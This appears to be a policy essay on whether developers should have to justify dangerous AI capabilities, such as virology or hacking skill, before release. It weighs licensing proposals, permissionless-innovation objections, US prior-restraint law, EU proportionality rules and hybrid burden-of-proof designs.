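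Irreversibility is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on a developer that wants to publish a virology model, because nobody can recall published weights. The argument is weaker when a developer wants to run a hacking model on its own computers, since it can cut off customers' access. Refusals can also do permanent harm if people die for lack of a vaccine, but a regulator can reconsider a refusal the next year.

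Finally, members of the public can't opt out of the risk, because refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect them from an attack that somebody else plans with it. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a 2023 forum post, argues that developers should have to bring evidence of safety to a government-approved body, instead of leaving a small team of auditors to find evidence of danger. The public also includes patients who want the vaccines that these capabilities could help produce, and officials may not speak for them. That is a reason to make the reviewer count benefits properly, but it doesn't show who should lose when the review is inconclusive.

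### Unlawful until justified

*From Transparency to Justification* (2022), by law professors Malgieri and Pasquale, is the best-known academic proposal for putting the burden of proof on developers. They observe that governments usually presume a company's AI is legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. They propose "unlawfulness by default" instead. A company would first assess its own system and, if the risk was high, would need a regulator's approval before putting it on the market.

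In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) would require a company to show that its system is secure, doesn't discriminate, is accurate, is appropriate for its use and lets people correct its errors. This extends a rule in the GDPR, which already requires organisations to show that they comply with its principles. The company would publish its justification, or a summary, so that people could challenge it. Audits and licence renewals could catch companies that later broke their promises.

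They take their definition of high risk from the draft of the EU's AI Act, which lists AI in products such as cars, toys and medical devices, and AI used in eight areas that include policing, hiring, education and border control. Regulators could begin with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people. Smaller companies might face lighter duties but wouldn't be exempt, since a start-up whose software grades students can do a lot of damage.

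One of the proposal's examples is researchers' finding that people who searched for Parkinson's disease on Bing tended to move their mouse with distinctive tremors, too slight for a human to notice. Under the proposal, a hospital could get a licence to use this for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to avoid hiring people who might become ill could not.

They also point out that banning a product after launch can hurt the people who use it. After Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many users were distressed at losing it. A review before launch would have spared the regulator from having to choose between leaving an unlawful product in use and upsetting people who had come to depend on it.

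The proposal fits dangerous capabilities only in part, because most of its criteria concern decisions about individuals. A general-purpose model could be accurate, fair and easy to correct, and still be very good at attacking hospitals. Malgieri and Pasquale say that AI which constantly tries to break into websites should be "similarly suspect and restricted", but they don't explain how to license a model that can do this and many other things. Approval would also come before sale, not before training. A legislature could keep the presumption but replace the criteria with a requirement that developers show a need for each dangerous capability.

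### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a prominent opponent of this approach. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he contrasts the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to get permission first, with permissionless innovation, which lets them go ahead without it. He accepts that many rules fall in between, but thinks the crucial question is which principle is the default. The R Street Institute says precaution treats new algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent".

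The phrase "presumption of guilt" is effective but a little misleading. Courts presume that people are innocent because a mistake can send an innocent person to prison, while wrongly refusing to allow an AI capability costs a company money and deprives the public of a useful product. Drug companies already have to prove that a new medicine works before selling it, and few people think of this as a presumption of guilt.

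Thierer's side has a better argument, which is that developers can't justify a capability by uses nobody has foreseen. When physicists built the first laser in 1960, people called it a solution looking for a problem. Nobody applying for permission to build it would have listed barcode scanners or eye surgery. A model's virology skill could easily have unforeseen uses too.

A duty limited to a few dangerous capabilities would not affect most of this experimentation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe another reply, that rules for models put the work on developers and leave users free to apply AI as they see fit. A hospital that found a new use for an approved model wouldn't have to justify anything. The duty would still prevent some unforeseen uses of the dangerous capabilities themselves. Researchers could apply for access when they had an idea, but some wouldn't have the idea until they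 had tried the model.

Officials may also be bad at judging need. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes too fast for an agency to collect. New rules are also slow to update. He would rely mainly on general law, such as compensation for people harmed by a product. Winter and Bullock think regulating AI well will be unusually hard. In *Radical Optionality*, they recall forecasts that kept predicting solar power would level off or shrink while it was growing by about 25% a year.

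Officials will make mistakes, but if the developer carries the burden, officials only have to decide whether its evidence is persuasive, not discover a capability's uses themselves. Compensation also works badly for the largest harms. At $10 million a life, an outbreak that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, which no AI company could pay. Dickinson's approach is much better suited to smaller harms, such as bad tax advice from a chatbot.

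*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues that a government certificate of safety will mostly provide false comfort if developers can't stop their own models from making things up. This is a fair warning about certificates, but it hardly supports deciding in the developer's favor when everyone is unsure.

### Who can afford to apply

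Evidence on hospital certificates of need suggests that licensing tends to help companies that are already large. Dickinson gives the recent example of Bluesky, a small rival to the major social media platforms, which stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required platforms to check their users' ages. Thierer told a House committee in 2025 that compliance costs are especially hard on what he calls "Little Tech".

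How much the burden of proof disadvantages small companies depends on the kind of model. Suppose preparing a case costs $5 million. That is 0.5% of the budget for a $1 billion general-purpose model, which no small company could afford to build anyway. For a start-up spending $2 million on a genome model, the case would cost two and a half times as much as the model. Exempting small developers would be dangerous, since small biology models can have the capabilities that worry people most. The government could instead pay for their reviews or approve whole classes of low-risk models at once.

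Requiring approval also gives officials power over the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration that can block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. A heavy burden on developers makes this easier, because an official who wants to refuse can say that the evidence didn't persuade him. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would limit the abuse but not eliminate it.

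### Countries that don't ask

A country that demands justifications might fall behind its rivals. The R Street Institute credits the permissionless approach with making American technology companies "global powerhouses" and warns about competition from China, which is real. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, and *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptical observers rated it highly.

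The argument is strongest for hacking. If an American regulator refused to approve a model that writes attacks and a foreign company then published a similar one, American hospitals would face attackers with a tool that their defenders lacked. But a sensible test of need would treat a rival's model as a good reason for defenders to have one too, and the regulator could approve it only for them.

The argument is weaker for biology. A country gains little from being first to give the public a chatbot that can help a novice make a virus. It might gain from better vaccine research, but it can get most of that benefit by giving vetted laboratories access.

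Rivals may not be as free as the argument assumes, either. According to the James Madison Institute, China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement for products already in use, but regulators later started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values". The institute presents this as a warning to Washington. The example also suggests that a country can require approval and still have strong AI companies, although a test of ideology may hold developers back less than a test of need would.

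### Prior restraint in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop speech before it happens. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyzes which restrictions on AI might count as prior restraints. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, so the paper's warnings about regulation don't come from opponents of it.

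A court would first have to decide whether the restriction affects speech. In the 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein that he needed a licence under arms export law to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court ruled that his code was speech. The appeal court distinguished code that people read from the version that only a machine reads, and the dispute ended without a Supreme Court ruling.

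Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which nobody can read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes the same view of weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees with the general approach and argues that choosing training data is an editorial decision. If he is right, asking a developer why its model needs virology papers is a bit like asking a newspaper editor to justify a story before printing it.

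Suppose researchers find a way to train a small model to design contagious flu viruses, and the government forbids them to publish the method. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government hadn't met its heavy burden. Mark and Scher take the test from this case to be whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

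The government has met that test in court at least once. In 1979 a district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher think a ban on AI research would need hard evidence of destruction, which they said did not exist in September 2025. The evidence on hacking has become much stronger since then, but a paper about a training method is still several steps away from an attack. A duty to justify publishing research would therefore probably fail.

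A duty to justify releasing a model has better prospects. Mark and Scher treat a licence for release as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if it comes with four safeguards:

1. clear standards for approving or refusing;
2. a prompt decision;
3. a right to go to court;
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The fourth safeguard fits poorly with a duty to justify, because the government would have to show in court that its refusal was right. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the company with the virology skill could fail to persuade the regulator and then win in court. Current federal practice is also hard to reconcile with the first safeguard. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't even know which models the administration's unpublished framework covers.

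A court might not require the safeguards if it decided that the rule concerned how people release models rather than what the models express. The level of proof would also change:

| How the court sees the restriction | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| A ban on publishing research | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| A limit on speech about certain subjects | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
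| A limit on speech that ignores its subject | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it |
| Not a limit on speech | A rational link to a legitimate aim |

Blocking answers about biological weapons might fall in the second row, because it singles out a subject. Governments usually lose such cases, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, even when the support consisted of lessons in peaceful conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think help with biological weapons is similar enough for the same reasoning to apply, but some judges might find the danger of people losing control of AI too speculative.

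Others are less hopeful. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave only a narrow path for regulating open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing law, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems wise because most of these protections are good practice anyway. The drawback is that an American regulator may have to carry the burden of persuasion in court, regardless of its own procedure.

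### Necessity and proportionality in the EU

An EU rule requiring developers to justify dangerous capabilities would itself face a similar necessity test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and the freedom to run a business. Any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect their essence, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. If a developer challenged the rule, the EU would have to show that it helps protect people, that a milder rule (such as requiring safeguards alone) wouldn't protect them as well, and that the burden on researchers and companies isn't excessive.

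The EU can restrict a product without certain proof that it is dangerous. In 1998 it banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, argued that the science didn't justify the ban. An EU court upheld the ban in 2002, ruling that the authorities could act while the science was uncertain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. For AI, test results showing that a model helps people with dangerous tasks would be a much stronger legal basis for restrictions than a general fear of powerful models.

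Once the EU has justified a rule, it can place the burden of proof on companies in individual cases, as it already does for some of the most hazardous chemicals. If a company can't show that it adequately controls the risk, it may use such a chemical only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. In 2016 the European Commission let a company keep selling two lead-based pigments for uses such as road markings. Sweden sued, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the permission because the Commission had granted it while still unsure whether safer pigments were suitable alternatives. The Commission must refuse permission if that doubt remains. These rules come very close to a full duty to justify, although it is easier to judge whether one pigment can replace another than to compare two AI models.

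### Sharing the burden

A legislature could put the full burden of proof on developers only for capabilities above a high threshold. Aguirre proposes something similar for safety, with licences whose requirements rise with a system's capability. Developers of the least capable systems would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most capable would have to guarantee that a system was safe and controllable before building it. A high threshold would spare most companies, but some would stay just below it, and others would dispute the measurements. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would let officials move the threshold, which would make it harder to evade but give those officials a great deal of power.

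A milder design would require developers to give reasons without letting anyone refuse permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a comparable plan for safety testing, in which a federal centre must evaluate a model before release but can't block it. A duty to give reasons would take little work and be hard for officials to abuse. It might also lead careless companies to remove capabilities they don't need. The developer of the hospital model with the useless virus skill would have to write down that the skill came with a bulk download, and would probably remove it first. A determined company could give vague reasons and carry on. Even this duty could face a legal challenge in the United States. Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) warns that laws forcing AI companies to disclose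 information may breach the First Amendment.

The burden could also shift once someone has measured a capability, as it does in patent cases. For the virology skill, the regulator would first have to show that the model, without its filters, gives people serious help with dangerous tasks. The company would then have to produce evidence of its purpose, the alternatives and the benefits, and would lose if the reviewer was still undecided. A company that refused to allow testing should carry the burden from the start, because otherwise it could win by preventing the measurement. In the United States, a cautious legislature might shift only the burden of production and leave the government to persuade the court.

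| Design | Virology skill, if the evidence stays balanced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer carries the full burden | Refused | Blocks some skills worth having |
| Government carries the full burden | Approved | Rewards companies for not testing |
| Developer carries it above a threshold | Refused only if the skill is above the threshold | Companies can stop just short |
| Developer gives reasons only | Approved, with an explanation | Can't stop a determined company |
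| Burden shifts after measurement | Refused once tests show serious help | Comes after the model exists |

The shifting burden of proof suits hacking better than virology, because hacking skill is hard to leave out of a model. By the time a test reveals skill in virology, it is too late to filter the training data cheaply. A developer that deliberately adds data on dangerous human viruses could reasonably carry the burden of proof before training begins.

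Deadlines can undo any of these designs. In the testing plan that the Institute for Security and Technology discusses, a company may release its model if the evaluators don't finish in time. If a duty to justify had the same rule, an understaffed regulator would approve the virology skill by default, even if the law put the burden on the company. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, the shortage of staff would halt every release, and American courts might object to the delay. A better default would be to let vetted laboratories use the skill until the reviewer finishes the case.
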